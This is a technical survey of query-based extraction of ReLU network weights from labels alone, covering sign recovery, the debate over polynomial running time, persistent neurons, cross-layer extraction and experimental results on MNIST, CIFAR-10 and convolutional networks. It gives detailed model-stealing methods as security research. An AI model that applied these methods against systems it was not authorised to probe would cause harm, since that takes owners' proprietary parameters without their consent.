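The team tested this on networks with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 128 neurons. When they computed the cosines in input space, the prediction held in the second layer of an untrained network but failed in deeper layers, because the local linear map stretches some directions and compresses others. Computing the cosines in the visible space fixed this for the untrained network. In a trained network, the results still differed from the prediction because many neurons have similar weights, so even the inactive-side normal may point partly towards w.

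To correct for this, they rescale the visible space using the weight vectors of all the other neurons in the layer. If these are the columns wⱼ, the correction matrix is

C = Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ,

and the attacker multiplies w and both normals by C^(−1/2) before computing the cosines. This shrinks the directions in which many other neurons have large weights and stretches those in which few do. The attacker doesn't need any signs to compute C, since wⱼ and −wⱼ give the same matrix.

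The correction also makes the target's contribution stand out more, because C leaves out the target. When r is about half the width of the layer, the extra variance roughly doubles. Ito and colleagues derived this factor for random weights. They then measured the quantity it depends on in two layers of a random network and two of a trained one, and every measurement was within about 8% of the prediction.

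The number of dual points needed follows from these variances. In a layer of n neurons with r and q both about n/2, the variance is about 2/n on the inactive side and 2/n + 4/n = 6/n on the active side. For each dual point, let D be the squared cosine on one side minus the squared cosine on the other. If the first side is the active one, the mean of D is 4/n. The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance V has variance 2V², so

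Var(D) ≈ 2(6/n)² + 2(2/n)² = 80/n².

After N dual points, the average of D is therefore

T = √N · (4/n) / (√80/n) ≈ 0.45√N

standard errors above zero. (This T is a test statistic, not the neuron.) Reaching three standard errors takes N = 9 × 80/16 = 45 dual points, whatever the width. The estimate treats dual points as independent and ignores any correlation between the two cosines at the same point, so it is a guide to the order of magnitude rather than a guarantee.

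Apart from the correction matrix, the two methods differ mainly in how they combine the evidence. Normal Alignment gives every dual point one vote, however small the difference between its cosines. The cosine method averages the differences, so dual points with larger differences count for more.

### The projection test

An attacker who knows enough about the other neurons can find the active side without statistics. The inactive-side normal is a weighted sum of the other active neurons' weight vectors, while the active-side normal also contains w. If w lies outside the span of those other vectors (the set of all their weighted sums), only the inactive-side normal lies within it.

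The three-input network shows this at a single dual point. The other neurons, A and B, have weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which span all vectors whose third entry is zero. Of the two normals at s₁, (2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, −1), only the first is in this span, so T must be off on the side where the attacker measured it.

One point on that side, where T should be off, is (0.5, 1, 2.6). With weights (1, 2, −1) and zero bias, T's input there is 0.5 + 2 − 2.6 = −0.1, so T is off. With weights (−1, −2, 1), the input would be +0.1 and T would be on. T's weights are therefore (1, 2, −1), which completes the worked example except for T's scale.

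The test works only if the other neurons' weight vectors don't span the whole visible space. This always holds in a first layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, because 127 vectors can't span 784 dimensions. In the next layer, the visible space has only about 64 dimensions, so the other 127 vectors normally span all of it. Both normals then pass, and the test doesn't identify the active side.

Ito and colleagues get around this by using the cosine method first. They fix a neuron's sign as soon as its result reaches three standard errors, and then they know at which dual points that neuron is off. They leave it out of the span at those points and repeat the projection test on the remaining neurons. The spans get smaller with each sign they fix, until the test can determine or check the remaining signs.

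Tang and colleagues combine statistics with linear algebra in a similar way. They use Normal Alignment to identify, with high confidence, neurons that are off at a given point, and remove those neurons' coefficients from the linear system of Canales-Martínez and Santos. They also add equations from other facets between the same two classes, reached by crossing only bends caused by earlier layers. The coefficients are the same on these facets up to the unknown length of the normal. They eliminate this length by using only the part of each equation perpendicular to the measured normal. In a third layer of 256 neurons, this left only 65 unknowns. However, removing even one neuron that is actually on can make the solution wrong, and in that layer they relied on votes with majorities as low as 60%.

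Errors in the recovered weights make all of these tests less decisive, because no measured normal lies exactly in any span. Ito and colleagues therefore add a final correction step. They check whether each collected normal lies close enough to the span of the neurons that should be on under the current signs, and count the failures. They then flip whichever single sign reduces the count most, and repeat until no single flip helps. This can miss a pair of wrong signs that only flipping both would fix. Some normals may also fail when all the signs are right, because the attacker never recovered some neurons that are almost always off.

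### How the methods compare

Ito and colleagues compared the cosine method with boundary walking on a network trained on MNIST, with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 128 neurons. They used the same 50 dual points per neuron for both methods and tested the second to fifth hidden layers, leaving out neurons that were always on or always off. The cosine method got 506 of 510 signs right, while boundary walking got 337 and guessing would get about 255. For boundary walking, the share of correct signs fell from 82% in the second layer to 53% in the fifth. The cosine method's four errors were all among its low-confidence results, and the projection test corrected them.

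Tang and colleagues tested Normal Alignment and boundary walking, alone and in combination with the extended linear system, on two networks with smaller inputs. Their CIFAR-10 network has 192 inputs and eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their MNIST network has 64 inputs, three hidden layers of 96 neurons and one of 32.

| Method | Dual points per neuron | Correct signs, CIFAR-10 (of 512) | Correct signs, MNIST (of 320) |
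|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary walking | 200 | 414 | 255 |
| Boundary walking | 1,000 | 470 | 277 |
| Normal Alignment | 200 | 495 | 307 |
| Boundary walking + linear system | 200 | 425 | 278 |
| Boundary walking + linear system | 1,000 | 469 | 296 |
| Normal Alignment + linear system | 200 | 512 | 320 |

The main result, 512 signs against 469, therefore compares two combined methods. Without the linear system, Normal Alignment still did better with a fifth of the dual points, but it made 17 mistakes on the CIFAR-10 network.

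Normal Alignment's mistakes were much easier to repair than boundary walking's. An attacker who ranks the neurons in a layer by confidence has to try both signs for every neuron from the most confident mistake down. For Normal Alignment on the CIFAR-10 network, the worst case was a mistake ranked 50th of 64, which leaves 15 neurons and 32,768 combinations. For boundary walking with 1,000 dual points, the worst case ranked 13th, which leaves 2⁵² combinations.

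Several features of these experiments favour the newer methods. Ito and colleagues used 50 dual points, far fewer than the 100 to 1,000 that Carlini and colleagues ask for. With 50 votes, boundary walking could reach the 99.7% confidence that Ito and colleagues counted as high only if about 74% of the votes agreed, which helps explain why none of its results did. Tang and colleagues used more dual points, but in the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network only about 2% of them produced a vote, which left about 22 votes per neuron. On MNIST, they discarded a dual point whenever the first bend came from a known layer, although the original method can continue past such a bend. That left about two votes per neuron in the last layer.

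Both teams also wrote their own implementations of the method they were trying to beat. The difference in first-layer accuracy between 54% and 100% suggests that implementation choices matter. Carlini and colleagues got all 832 signs right with boundary walking on the original CIFAR-10 architecture, so enough usable votes can make up for weak ones. The more certain advantage of the newer methods is that they need less extra work, because they use normals that the attacker has to measure anyway.

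All these comparisons assume that the attacker knows the earlier layers and the current signatures exactly. The newer methods depend on this because they use the local linear map to translate every normal, and boundary walking depends on it too. Ito and colleagues have run their sign recovery on estimated earlier layers as part of a complete attack, but only in networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer.

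## Whether the attack runs in polynomial time

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, if the work grows with the cube of the size, doubling the size multiplies the work by eight. With exponential growth, each fixed increase in size multiplies the work by the same factor, so large problems soon become impractical.

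Carlini and colleagues claim to recover all the weights of a ReLU network from labels in polynomial time and with polynomially many queries. They don't state the polynomial or its variables. They describe the earlier attack on logits as polynomial in the number of neurons, and Ito and colleagues take the new claim to mean polynomial in the number of neurons and the depth. The polynomial must also include the number of inputs and the bits of precision, because finding each boundary normal takes about d₀·log₂(1/ε) queries.

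The claim covers fully connected ReLU networks with any number of classes, under the four standard assumptions. Carlini and colleagues exclude neurons that don't affect the shape of the decision boundary, and systems of equations whose determinant is exactly zero. They consider both unlikely in normally trained networks that weren't designed to resist the attack, so the claim is about typical networks. They support it with an algorithm, heuristic arguments and measurements on one trained network, but they don't prove a theorem.

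### Four premises

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| A polynomial number of queries yields enough varied dual points for every neuron | Assumed. The estimate that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the width relies on neurons being on and off evenly |
| Rank tests group the dual points correctly | Partly proved. Dual points of one neuron pass in exact arithmetic, but some other groups pass too |
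| Each sign vote favours the right side by a margin that doesn't vanish in large or deep networks | Heuristic for boundary walking, with measurements. Proved for Normal Alignment if the later layers' factors are random Gaussian numbers |
| Numerical errors stay small | Assumed. Measured one layer at a time, with exact earlier layers |

Grouping the dual points doesn't stop the attack from running in polynomial time, because the number of comparisons grows at most with the square of the number of dual points. A simulation in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* needed 2.65 billion comparisons for 300,000 dual points. False groups can make the result wrong. The checks that Ito and colleagues use against them also take little computation, but they are heuristics.

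Numerical error can grow exponentially with depth, but in theory this doesn't rule out a polynomial-time attack. If each layer multiplies the error by C, L layers multiply it by C^L, which the attacker can offset with L·log₂C extra bits of precision. These bits take little extra computation, but the victim network must compute with them too. Real networks use a fixed precision. If each layer lost one decimal digit, 64-bit arithmetic would run out of digits after about 16 layers. Ito and colleagues describe reliable extraction under realistic noise as an open problem.

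### Waiting for a neuron to switch

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito and colleagues challenge the assumption that every neuron yields enough dual points. Suppose the attacker needs K dual points from each neuron, and the rarest neuron accounts for a share q of all the dual points that turn up. The total cost of measuring the normals is then about

(K/q) · 2d₀ · log₂(1/ε) queries.

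If all n neurons turned up equally often, q would be 1/n and the total running time would be polynomial. But the attack starts from random inputs, so a neuron that is nearly always on or nearly always off at those inputs rarely turns up. If 1/q grows exponentially, so does the running time.

Ito and colleagues fix a distribution of inputs and a small probability η. They call a neuron η-persistent if it is off with probability at most η, and η-dead if it is on with probability at most η. An attacker who can test N random inputs will probably never see such a neuron switch if η is well below 1/N.

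For example, suppose the input to a neuron's ReLU follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean is five standard deviations above zero. The neuron is off on about 3 in 10 million inputs, so the attacker has to try about 3.5 million inputs to find one where it is off. At six standard deviations, this takes about a billion inputs, and at seven, about 780 billion.

Dual points of such a neuron are even rarer, because the neuron has to switch between on and off at a point on the decision boundary. Ito and colleagues collected a million dual points and found that each neuron's share was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on. This is the probability that the neuron is on at one of two random inputs and off at the other, which makes sense because the attack starts by searching between two random inputs. If the same rule held across all 832 hidden neurons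 of the CIFAR-10 network, and every neuron except the one in the example were on half the time, that neuron would account for about one dual point in 700 million.

To find out how common such neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, five on MNIST (average accuracy 94.7%) and five on Fashion-MNIST (84.8%). They then used random Gaussian inputs to estimate, for each layer, the probability that the most persistent neuron was off and the probability that the most nearly dead neuron was on. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth. If a neuron never switched in the sample, its true probability of switching may be zero or too small to measure.

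So the number of random searches needed to find a layer's rarest switch grows exponentially with the layer's depth. In their October 2025 preprint, Ito and colleagues concluded that the attack does not always run in polynomial time. The version they published at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026 keeps this conclusion, and its abstract puts more emphasis on the damage a single persistent neuron can do.

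The exponential trend was measured over 20 layers and applies to random search, so it doesn't show that every attack needs that many queries. An attacker who knows the earlier layers could look for inputs that produce unusual hidden values instead of drawing inputs at random.

A short calculation shows why depth has this effect even before training. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a layer's outputs for two unrelated inputs point partly in the same direction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them. In a wide network with random weights and no biases, a standard formula gives the cosine one layer later:

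[√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

For two perpendicular inputs, c starts at 0 and rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.85 after nine. The tenth layer therefore receives nearly the same direction whatever the input is. The mean of a neuron's ReLU input there is typically about √(0.85/0.15) ≈ 2.4 standard deviations above or below zero. This signed distance varies between neurons like a Gaussian, so about 2% of neurons have a mean more than five standard deviations above zero. In a layer of 256, about five neurons are at least as persistent as the one in the example, and about five others are equally close to dead.

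The effect is much weaker in shallow networks. Ito and colleagues report that Canales-Martínez and colleagues mentioned that persistent neurons could exist but found none in their network. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues also found none in trained networks with four and six hidden layers. But rare switches already matter at that depth. In the CIFAR-10 network of Carlini and colleagues, they raised the number of dual points into the millions.

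### What one missing neuron does

Leaving out a dead neuron does no harm on typical inputs, because it outputs zero on them, but a persistent neuron affects later layers on almost every input. Some neurons can't be switched off, such as the second-layer neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 1), because h₁ and h₂ are never negative.

Suppose the attacker leaves out a persistent neuron and goes on to recover a target neuron in the next layer. Let u be the target's weight on the missing neuron and w the vector of its weights on the others. When the attacker moves slightly along one of the target's dual spaces, the missing neuron's output changes by some amount z and the other outputs by a vector y. The target's input stays at zero, so

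w·y + u·z = 0.

The attacker doesn't know z, so they look for the unit vector w that keeps w·y as close to zero as possible over all the movements. This is the eigenvector of the matrix A = ⟨yyᵀ⟩ with the smallest eigenvalue, where the angle brackets mean an average over the movements. But if we multiply the equation above by y and take the average, the true w satisfies

Aw = −uβ, with β = ⟨zy⟩.

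So the true w is an eigenvector of A only if u is zero or β is parallel to w. Otherwise the attacker gets the wrong weights, even with unlimited dual points and exact arithmetic.

Ito and colleagues prove an upper bound on the angle θ between the true and estimated weights. With w scaled to length one, α = ⟨z²⟩ and G = A − ββᵀ/α, the bound is

tan θ ≤ |w·β| / (α + βᵀG⁺β) · √( Σ (qᵢ·β)² / (μᵢ − λ₁)² ).

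Here G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of A, and the sum runs over the eigenvectors qᵢ of G with nonzero eigenvalues μᵢ. Their proof also gives w·β = −αu, so the error bound is small when the missing neuron has little weight in the target.

To measure the error, they left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer of trained networks and recovered neurons in the tenth from 50 dual points each. The bound closely matched the measured errors. More dual points reduced the error at first, but then it levelled off. As the network width d grew, 1 − cos θ shrank roughly as 1/d on MNIST and as 1/d^1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. If 1 − cos θ were exactly 1/d, the recovered weights at width 256 would be off by about 5 degrees, which is a large error because the attack's next steps depend on accurate weights.

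### Cross-layer extraction

Ito and colleagues also propose a fix called cross-layer extraction. ReLU leaves a persistent neuron's input unchanged, so the neuron's output is an affine function of the previous layer's output. Its weights therefore combine with those of the next layer, and the attacker can recover the combined weights from the next layer's activation boundaries.

Take two inputs and two first-layer neurons,

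h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 100),

followed by a second-layer neuron C = ReLU(h₁ + 3h₂ − 306). For inputs of ordinary size h₂ is always on, so the attacker has found h₁ but not h₂. Replacing h₂ with x₁ + 2x₂ + 100 turns C's input into

h₁ + 3x₁ + 6x₂ − 6.

In the extended coordinates (h₁, x₁, x₂), C's activation boundary is therefore a plane with normal (1, 3, 6). The attacker can compute all three coordinates for any input.

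Suppose the attacker has found three dual points of C, at the inputs (3, −1), (6, −3) and (−2, 2). In the extended coordinates they are (3, 3, −1), (6, 6, −3) and (0, −2, 2). Subtracting the first from the other two gives two directions in the plane, and their cross product gives the normal:

(3, 3, −2) × (−3, −5, 3) = −(1, 3, 6)

The 1 is C's weight on h₁. The other two entries, (3, 6), are three times (1, 2), the weights of the persistent neuron that the attacker couldn't find directly.

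The dual points have to come from different cells. If x₁ were positive at all three points, h₁ would always equal x₁, and the attacker couldn't separate C's weight on h₁ from its merged weight on x₁. This redundancy also makes the ordinary rank test useless. Wherever x₁ is positive, the vector (1, −1, 0) is perpendicular to every movement in the extended coordinates, whichever neuron is involved. There are so many such vectors that every pair of dual points passes the test.

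Ito and colleagues therefore look for a vector that is perpendicular to the movements along the dual spaces, but not to movements in general. Let Mᵢ be the matrix that maps input movements at dual point i to the extended coordinates, and let the columns of Nᵢ be the directions of its dual space. They choose the v that maximises

Σ |vᵀMᵢ|² / Σ |vᵀMᵢNᵢ|².

If all the dual points belong to one neuron, the denominator can be almost zero while the numerator is not. On MNIST networks, distinguishing correct groups from groups with one wrong member took three dual points at widths of 128 and 256, and four at width 64.

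Once the attacker has a reliable group of three dual points, they can add others one at a time. But finding the first group may mean checking triples, and the number of triples grows as n³, where n is the number of dual points. A million dual points form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, so a direct search takes polynomial time but is far from practical.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker learns only a weighted sum of their weight vectors from each neuron in the next layer. With p persistent neurons, the attacker needs at least p such sums, which together span the same space as the original weight vectors. The attacker uses any p independent sums as the weights of p substitute neurons without ReLU. Ito and colleagues tested this on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer. In each case, the recovered vectors gave the right number of persistent neurons,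 and the largest angle between the recovered and true spaces was about 10⁻⁸. These tests assumed dual points without measurement noise.

If a neuron that switches elsewhere is on at every dual point the attacker has for the target, its weights can contaminate the sum. Ito and colleagues therefore recommend using next-layer neurons for which each ordinary neuron is on at some dual points and off at others.

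Cross-layer extraction doesn't recover the persistent neurons' individual weights when there are several, and it never recovers their signs or separate biases. In the example, the attacker learns the merged bias of −6 but not that it comes from 3 × 100 − 306. The copy is correct as long as h₂ stays on. Where x₁ + 2x₂ is below −100, the victim's h₂ is zero, but the copy still uses the negative value that the ReLU would have set to zero.

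Such failures are rare on inputs drawn from the distribution used to define persistent and dead neurons. If n neurons are η-persistent and m are η-dead, the copy is correct on a random input from that distribution with probability at least 1 − (n + m)η. Thirteen neurons like the one with a mean of five standard deviations would cause at most about four errors per million inputs.

If the other premises hold, the attack can still run in polynomial time when the goal is a copy that is right on all but a fraction φ of random inputs, rather than exact recovery. In a network with N neurons, the attacker can treat any neuron that switches with probability below φ/N as fixed. They only have to find the switches of the remaining neurons, which takes a number of random searches that grows polynomially with N and 1/φ. The guarantee doesn't extend to inputs from another distribution, including inputs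 chosen to expose a difference between the copy and the victim.

### Confident mistakes about signs

Boundary walking always finishes in polynomial time if the attacker fixes the number of votes in advance, but it is harder to ensure that all the signs are right. If every vote favours the right side by a margin δ, the number of votes needed for this grows with 1/δ² and only logarithmically with the number of neurons. The total stays polynomial unless δ shrinks faster than any polynomial. Carlini and colleagues expect the difference in speed that the votes rely on to be about the same at every width and depth, but they measured it on only one network.

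A good average margin doesn't help with a neuron whose votes favour the wrong side. If the most confident mistake in a layer of n neurons is at rank r, the attacker may have to try

2^(n − r + 1) combinations.

In one layer of 64 neurons, Tang and colleagues found that boundary walking got nine signs wrong, one of them at rank 20. That leaves 45 neurons, ranked 20 to 64, and 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible sign combinations. On their MNIST network, boundary walking and the linear system together got a sign wrong at rank 15 in a layer of 96, which leaves 82 neurons and 2⁸² combinations.

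An attacker could search more efficiently by first changing one sign, then two, and so on. In the layer with nine wrong signs, this would find the right combination after at most about 1.2 billion attempts. But if a fixed share of the signs is wrong in every layer, the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the width.

Tang and colleagues say that combining Normal Alignment with the linear system recovers all the signs in polynomial time. The running time is polynomial by design, but the evidence that the method recovers every sign correctly comes from experiments on two networks.

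### Networks built to resist extraction

No efficient attack can work on every ReLU network, as the networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed show. Carlini and colleagues also mention Blum and Rivest's 1993 result that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain network of three threshold neurons can fit a set of examples. That result is less relevant here, because in their setting the learner is given the examples and can't choose queries.

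Cryptography provides a hardness argument for attackers who do choose their queries. A pseudorandom function is a function with a secret key that nobody without the key can distinguish from a random function in polynomial time, even by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist, and they design block ciphers to behave in a similar way. A ReLU network can compute any of them, because it can carry out logical operations on bits:

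NOT a = 1 − a

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

An attacker could try to expose the network's inner workings by submitting numbers between 0 and 1, but the network can prevent this. It first rounds each input x with

r(x) = 5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6),

which is 0 up to 0.4 and 1 from 0.6 onwards. It also computes a penalty t(x), which is 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.3 and 0.7, and stays 0 beyond them. Let F be a pseudorandom function with outputs 0 and 1, computed by a network that caps its output at 1. The logit for d inputs is

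F(r(x₁), …, r(x_d)) − t(x₁) − … − t(x_d) − ½,

and the label is "yes" when it is positive.

If any input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty is at least 1 and the label is "no", regardless of F's output. Otherwise every rounded input is exactly 0 or 1, so the label reveals at most one ordinary output of F. The attacker therefore learns only what they could learn by querying F with bits. If they could extract the network in polynomial time, they could predict F on new inputs, which would contradict its pseudorandomness. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no polynomial-time attack can extract every ReLU network from labels.

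This doesn't contradict Carlini and colleagues. In the constructed network, the decision boundary lies where the penalties add up to ½. Every rounded input there is exactly 0 or 1, so the neurons that compute F never switch along the boundary and have no dual points. Carlini and colleagues exclude this case, and somebody would have to build such a network on purpose.

Some networks can be hard to recover even if typical ones are easy, so neither this construction nor the one by Jagielski and colleagues shows how hard it is to recover trained networks. Nobody can prove the 2024 claim without first replacing "normally trained" with a mathematical condition. Persistent neurons are a more serious objection to the claim than these constructions, because Ito and colleagues found them in networks trained in the ordinary way.

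## What has been extracted in practice

For networks trained in the ordinary way, the evidence has to come from experiments, which differ greatly in how much the attacker had to learn from queries. In some, the researchers took part of the answer directly from the known network and tested a single step of the attack. In others, they started with only labels and the four standard assumptions. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024, but only for networks with up to four hidden neurons.

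### The CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters

The network that Carlini and colleagues attacked classifies 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. About 53% is normal for a fully connected ReLU network, and the team trained this one in a standard way, so it is a realistic example of its type. Few people would choose that type for images, where the best models get over 99%. The first hidden layer, which is the easiest to attack, contains 786,688 (84%) of the network's parameters.

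The team recovered the weights of most hidden neurons to 18 or more bits (an error in the 18th binary place is about 0.000004) in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors. They also got all 832 signs right, in an estimated 8.5 hours. The estimate adds up the average running times for layers one to four (15 minutes, 2.5 hours, 5 hours and 40 minutes), with 64 neurons processed at once. Even after they reran the doubtful neurons, the lowest confidence in a sign was 86% in the second layer and 88% in the third. The team could check these signs against the true ones, but a real attacker would have had to decide whether to trust them.

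A real attack would take much longer than these times suggest, because the team took several shortcuts:

- They calculated the boundary normals from the network's gradients instead of measuring them with queries. They describe the saving as a constant factor, but for this network the constant is about 300,000 queries per dual point. The calculated normals also have no measurement error.
- They left out the time needed to group the dual points. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, they grouped them by reading from the network which neuron had caused each bend. Carlini and colleagues say they checked afterwards that the rank test works.
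- They attacked each layer with the exact parameters of all earlier layers.
- For the sign test, they supplied the starting points and the boundary normals in advance, so the 8.5 hours cover only the walks. Ito and colleagues add that the test detected bends from the network's internal states, without error.

The experiment shows that each step works if every earlier step has worked perfectly. Carlini and colleagues write that they extracted all the parameters, which somewhat overstates the result, but they also say that they leave a complete attack using only queries to future work.

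The third shortcut may matter less than it seems for signatures. When Zirui Chen and colleagues tried their Normal Rank Check on this network with exact earlier layers, the smallest singular value was below 10⁻⁸ for matching pairs and close to 1 for the others. Errors of 0.000004 in the earlier weights would probably raise the value for matching pairs to around 10⁻⁵, still far below 1. The argument does not extend to signs, because a single wrong sign spoils the coordinates of every later layer.

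### Signatures with fewer shortcuts

Zirui Chen and colleagues repeated part of the CIFAR-10 experiment without reading the grouping from the network. They collected 100,000 dual points, still using gradients and exact values for the earlier layers. They recovered the signatures of all 256 neurons in the first layer and 238 of 256 in the second, with no parameter off by more than about 10⁻⁷. Perfect grouping would have recovered the same 238, so the other 18 were missing because the sample contained too few suitable dual points.

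They went further on a smaller MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, finding the dual points and measuring the normals with labels alone. They recovered every signature in the first two layers and 26 of 64 in the third, where they stopped to keep the running time practical. They didn't attempt the fourth layer in this experiment.

In the experiment, which covers only signatures, the largest parameter error was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the first layer, 4 × 10⁻¹³ in the second and 10⁻¹¹ in the third. The error grew even though the recovery of each layer started from the exact parameters of earlier layers, so deeper layers are harder to measure even without inherited errors.

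### A complete attack on a constructed network

Carlini and colleagues later added a complete label-only attack to the online version of their paper. The target network has 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons each and ten logits, for a total of 96 hidden neurons and 3,498 parameters. According to Ito and colleagues, the attack uses queries to find the dual points, groups them, and recovers signatures and signs. Carlini's team combined these procedures because they wanted to show that end-to-end extraction is feasible.

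Ito and colleagues object that this network is far too convenient. Its weights come from neither training nor the usual random initialisation. In each hidden layer, the weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, and the team adjusted the biases so that every neuron is on for about half of the sampled inputs. No neuron is therefore persistent or nearly dead, and each should yield plenty of dual points.

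The perpendicular weights make the signs easy. Suppose all neurons in the earlier layers are on. The local linear map Γ is then a product of orthogonal matrices, so it preserves lengths and angles, and ΓΓᵀ is the identity. The attacker steps in the direction wΓ, where w is the target neuron's weight vector. For another neuron in the same layer with weights wⱼ, the input changes in proportion to

(wⱼΓ)·(wΓ) = wⱼΓΓᵀwᵀ = wⱼ·w = 0.

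The step changes only the target's input, so the attacker has perfect control and can determine the sign with a single walk. On the inactive side, the boundary normal is a sum of the vectors wⱼΓ, so it is also perpendicular to the step, and the attacker can walk straight ahead without leaving the decision boundary.

The attacker still has to find dual points where all the earlier neurons are on, which for the third layer means 64 neurons at once. If each were on half the time, independently of the others, only one random input in 2⁶⁴ would qualify, so the attacker has to search for such points deliberately. Ito and colleagues point out that the orthogonal weights, adjusted biases and small number of layers all make this search easier than on an ordinary network.

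They are right about the signs, and the result provides little evidence about boundary walking on trained networks. It is still useful evidence about the other steps, because the attack had to measure its own normals and handle errors carried over from earlier layers. Its layers were also twice as wide as those in the trained networks that Ito and colleagues extracted.

### Trained networks extracted with labels alone

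Ito and colleagues published their end-to-end extraction in September 2026. They trained two networks on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, each with 784 inputs, ten logits and hidden layers of 16 neurons. In each pair, one network has four hidden layers (13,546 parameters) and the other has six (14,090 parameters). They used ordinary random starting weights and a standard training method, and did nothing to make the weights easier to recover.

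The attack first collects dual points, 20,000 for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each with six. It then works through the layers in order, using its own earlier estimates. It determines the signs with the cosine method, the projection test and the final correction step.

| Network | Hidden neurons recovered | Time to compute signatures | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 64 of 64 | 25 seconds | 98.477% |
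| MNIST, six hidden layers | 93 of 96 | 1 hour 6 minutes | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers | 64 of 64 | 2.5 minutes | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers | 95 of 96 | 47 minutes | 99.744% |

The four missing neurons were either dead or active on at most 1% of random Gaussian inputs. In both networks with six hidden layers, the fourth layer alone took about 40 minutes. Recovering all the signs took less than two minutes for each network with four hidden layers, but a single layer of a deeper network could take ten minutes. These times exclude collecting the dual points, which used almost all of the 5 billion to 105 billion queries per network.

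This is the strongest evidence so far that the whole method works on trained, fully connected networks, but it has limits besides the small width. The attack rejects a candidate neuron if it is too similar to a boundary normal, and Ito and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds that gave the best experimental results. Someone attacking an unknown network would have to assume that the same thresholds suit it. These networks also had no persistent neurons, so the experiments didn't test the attack on the problem that the same team had raised a year earlier.

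Oddly, the copy with the lowest agreement in the table is that of the MNIST network with four hidden layers, where no neuron was missing. Ito and colleagues suggest numerical errors and missing, almost-dead neurons as possible reasons for the remaining disagreements, but only numerical errors can apply to this network. The errors in its hidden weights don't seem large enough to explain the disagreements. They are at most 0.00001, so they should change the label only where the top two logits almost tie, and it seems unlikely that 1.5% of inputs are that close. The biases or the output layer, which that maximum doesn't cover, may be less accurate.

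### Agreement on noise and agreement on images

The agreement rates in the table were measured on standard Gaussian inputs, so they don't directly measure agreement on real images. Each pixel of a Gaussian input is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the picture looks like static. In a digit image, most pixels have the same background value and the rest form connected strokes. If image pixels run from 0 to 1, the chance that every pixel of a Gaussian input falls within that range is about 1 in 10³⁶⁶.

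If the recovered weights, biases and signs are right, the copy computes the same function on every input, including images. The small weight errors are therefore better evidence of how the copy performs on images than the agreement rates on noise are. The attack recovered every hidden neuron of the Fashion-MNIST network with four hidden layers, and the copy made no mistakes on noise, so it would be surprising if it did badly on pictures of clothing.

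A missing neuron is more worrying. Consider

ReLU(u·x − 3),

where u is a pattern of pixels scaled to length one. On Gaussian inputs, u·x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the neuron is on only 0.13% of the time and counts as almost dead. But a typical MNIST digit, with pixels from 0 to 1, has length about 9. It turns the neuron on whenever the cosine of its angle with u is above one third, which is easy for a digit that resembles the pattern. A copy without this neuron could agree on nearly all noise and still misread many images of one digit. Whether any of the four missing neurons behaves like this depends on how often it is on for real images.

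Errors in the biases could also matter more on images than on Gaussian inputs. A Gaussian input with 784 pixels has length about 28, three times that of a typical digit. Biases affect the output less, relative to the weights, when the input is longer, so a test on Gaussian inputs can miss a bias error that would change the label of an image.

A copy trained on the victim's answers tends to match the victim less well on noise than on real data, as Jagielski and colleagues found with their Fashion-MNIST copies. Weight recovery could well show the opposite pattern, because the attack starts from random inputs and finds the neurons that switch there.

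Any agreement rate also needs a baseline. If a digit classifier labeled 95% of noise inputs "8", a program that always answered "8" would agree with it 95% of the time. Judging the 98.5% figure therefore requires knowing how the victim's labels were distributed on the same noise.

### Convolutional networks with average pooling

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. LeNet-5, an early digit-recognition network often used as a test case, has 4,704 neurons in its first convolutional layer, which share six kernels of 25 weights each. All neurons with the same kernel have the same sign, so the attacker has to find six signs instead of 4,704.

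Weight sharing makes other parts of the extraction harder. Neighbouring neurons take their input from overlapping patches of the picture, so a change made for one neuron also affects others. Li and colleagues give this as one reason attacks on fully connected networks don't carry over directly.

After a convolution, a pooling layer usually shrinks the output by combining small blocks of neighbouring values. Average pooling replaces each block with its mean, a linear operation that the attacker can merge with the next layer's weights. The decision boundary still bends only where a neuron switches on or off.

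*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) presented the first label-only attack on convolutional networks, according to Zirui Chen and colleagues. The attack took 191 hours on the second convolutional layer of LeNet-5 and recovered every parameter to within about 0.000005.

Li and colleagues improved on it in May 2026 with an end-to-end attack. They recover one signature per channel (the group of neurons that share a kernel), then choose the signs and move on to the next layer. On several small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, their copies reached 100% prediction fidelity, meaning they gave the same label as the victim on every test input. The attack keeps a shortlist of possible solutions and depends on the right one being on it, which they call the retained-candidate assumption.

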